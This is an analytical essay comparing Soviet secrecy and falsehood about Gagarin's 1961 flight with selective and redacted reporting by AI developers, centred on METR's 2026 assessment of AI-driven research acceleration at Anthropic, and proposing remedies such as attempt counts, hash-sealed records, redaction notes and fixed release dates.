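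Even full access to the Soviet files would not have recovered some evidence, because it never existed. The craft carried a data recorder for the descent, but when the engineers opened it they found its tape torn and jammed. Somebody had replaced a missing washer with three cut by hand from thick white paper.

### Delay and falsehood

Besides withholding information, Soviet officials lied about Gagarin's landing. He ejected at about 7,000 metres and came down by parachute. According to the *Preliminary Report*, the cabin landed at 10:48 and he landed at 10:53, about 1.5 kilometres away. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies aviation records, required a pilot to land in the craft, so the officials who applied for the record concealed the parachute from the federation. They also gave it a false launch site.

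These lies had little to do with the secrecy of the name. TASS could reveal the name Vostok on 12 April without contradicting its earlier statements, because "satellite-ship" had been vague but true. But when officials admitted the parachute landing in 1971, they had to retract a story they had maintained for ten years. A developer that delays an announcement can test each statement it makes in the meantime by asking whether it could later publish the full record without retracting that statement.

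But a record can pass this test and still mislead. TASS never claimed that there had been only five test launches, so it could have published the missing two without a retraction. According to a description in Andrews and Siddiqi, the TASS announcement of the first satellite in 1957 was full of technical data about the orbit but did not name the people who built or launched the satellite, the type of rocket or the launch site. A long technical document from an AI company may likewise be accurate throughout and leave out what a reader most needs.

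### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent example of a selective record in AI is METR's 5 November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. These tasks have clear instructions and results that can be graded. METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to other work.

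Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by summing this up as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. The summary is fair but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. Journalists therefore select from the evidence again after the evaluator publishes it, even when they have no reason to favour the company.

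The main public evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found this score growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

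The answer also depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on the prospect of AI systems improving themselves, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could support a different story, of steady progress apart from one jump with Mythos. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that story out. Someone who studied only released models would have had an incomplete record, much like someone who studied only announced launches, even if none of the missing models had failed.

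Anthropic could have supported almost any impression with true numbers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that staff who answered informal emoji polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Anthropic could truthfully have reported either that its staff say they work 12 times faster or that progress may have sped up by only 10%.

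### The August risk report

In August, before METR published, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

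Anthropic's sentence was defensible as a best estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2 and its own staff thought the estimate might be too high. But most readers would not have guessed from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the company thought it might already have passed that point. This matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. When an estimate is close to a threshold, a developer should publish the uncertainty along with the number.

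A similar criticism had come earlier, in May, when METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. One reason was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had published a summary of the survey, and summaries usually hide these weaknesses.

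### What a reader can infer from a redacted report

Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence from the public version of the assessment. That version does include a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

A reader can still learn a good deal from the public version. METR's overall estimate of about two is close to the 1.9 it got from the published benchmark scores. If the hidden evidence had pointed strongly in another direction, METR would presumably have reached a different figure or explained the conflict. So the hidden evidence probably either agreed with the public evidence on the whole or pointed both ways and cancelled out. Mowshowitz goes further, taking METR to imply that the full case is stronger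 than the public one. That is possible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions weaken conclusions about the future more. Anthropic removed details of what was slowing the researchers down and what the company expected its next models to do, both of which would help predict whether the acceleration will continue. METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration also rests partly on its private judgement. Readers can trust the claim that progress has sped up more than any claim about why it did or what will happen next year.

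Outsiders can infer that missing results are bad only if the company would have published good ones. Anthropic has a reason to withhold even good results, because a description of an effective training method would be valuable to competitors whether or not it was frightening. Readers who always assume the worst may also come to believe in disasters that never happened, like the people who thought the Soviet Union had hidden the deaths of cosmonauts in space.

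A better clue is the check that Anthropic dropped halfway through. Anthropic and METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion for Anthropic to suppress, but Anthropic may have had a good idea of what METR would find. The decision could equally have come from a shortage of staff time. Readers can't tell which, but they know to ask because METR reported the cancellation.

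Anthropic's acceptance of METR's result is weak evidence that the result is right. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a House of Commons committee, the company's head for the UK and Ireland wrote that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Rapid progress worries legislators but appeals to customers and investors, so the company had reasons both to admit it and to play it down. White's admission that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify is more telling, because it doesn't help the company.

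White nevertheless refused to give the committee the unredacted version, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The committee's chair replied the same day, 4 December (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that reasons for withholding material from publication do not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

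Byrne seems right about that. A rival can't use a document it never sees, so Anthropic would need another reason to withhold it from the committee, such as a serious risk of a leak. That risk may be real, since members of parliament aren't used to guarding technical secrets, but the company could reduce it by letting a few of them read the document in a locked room. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report too, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then judge whether the redactions match the stated reason, though they would probably need expert help.

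### Publishing the number of attempts

The simplest remedy for failures left out of the record is for the developer to publish how many attempts it made. A company reporting a safety test would say how many times it ran the test, on how many versions of the model, and how many runs it discarded and why. With Vostok, one extra sentence giving the number of launches would have exposed the two missing failures.

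A success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Soviet engineers had fired the braking engine 18 times on the ground before Gagarin's flight, and The Space Review reports that it worked 17 times. Counting those firings would make the engine look very reliable, although two craft in orbit had already failed to brake in the right direction. An AI developer could count problems, prompts or complete runs, and get a different rate each time. It should therefore choose the unit, and what counts as success, before it starts. Whoever keeps the count could still misreport it, so an evaluator should be able to compare it with the company's logs.

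### Dated sealed records

A developer can prove that it wrote something down by a certain date without revealing what it wrote. It puts the document through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing one comma would produce a different code, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code. When the developer publishes the document years later, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match.

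If Anthropic agreed, METR could publish the code for the unredacted version of its assessment now without giving competitors anything useful. If the full text came out in 2028, readers would know that nobody had softened it in the meantime. A company could seal its forecasts for the next model in the same way, so that it couldn't later claim to have expected whatever happened.

The method proves that a document is old, not that it is true or complete. A company could also seal ten different forecasts and open only the one that came true. Soviet newsrooms were similarly told, for innocent reasons, to open one of their three envelopes about Gagarin's flight and destroy the others. To prevent selective opening, a developer would have to publish one code on a fixed day, perhaps each quarter, and commit to opening every document. Outsiders would at least notice if it then refused to open one.

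### A public note of each redaction

METR's table of missing evidence is a version of the third remedy, a public note of what kind of material a developer has removed, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it. Soviet readers had nothing comparable. Andrews and Siddiqi describe how the censors worked from secret lists of forbidden subjects, so a reader could not easily tell whether a subject was missing because nothing had happened or because nobody was allowed to mention it.

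Such notes can be hard to write. METR found it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. The notes also cover only material that was in the document to begin with. The February risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests and the staff survey. A note limited to those redactions would have missed this evidence. The note should therefore list the unpublished evidence behind each main conclusion as well as the deleted passages.

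An outside reviewer who has read the original can also say whether the deletions were reasonable, as METR did for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR published two versions of its review, one of them covering the report as it stood on 11 February, and explained in an appendix how they differed.

### Fixed release dates

Anthropic's reason for the redactions will weaken with time. Details of a training method may be valuable to a competitor this winter, but they will be worth much less once most developers have found something better. If progress has really doubled in speed, such secrets should go out of date faster. A company could therefore agree, before an assessment begins, to publish the redacted material after perhaps 18 months unless an outside body accepts a specific reason for keeping it secret longer. If the company set the date after reading the findings,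 it could choose a later one for bad news.

Some material should stay secret for longer, such as a way round a safeguard that companies still use. A late release also can't inform decisions made before it. But it can discourage a developer from distorting the truth, because its executives will probably still be working in the industry when the full text appears. The Soviet officials who hid the fact that Gagarin landed by parachute faced no scheduled release.

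The developer should release everything in a category agreed in advance, rather than choose what to release when the date arrives. In 2011, fifty years after the flight, Russian archivists published several collections of documents on the early space programme. Siddiqi found them useful but has no doubt that the selection had some bias, and he found the summary of 9 May 1961 only by going through the files of the Military-Industrial Commission himself.
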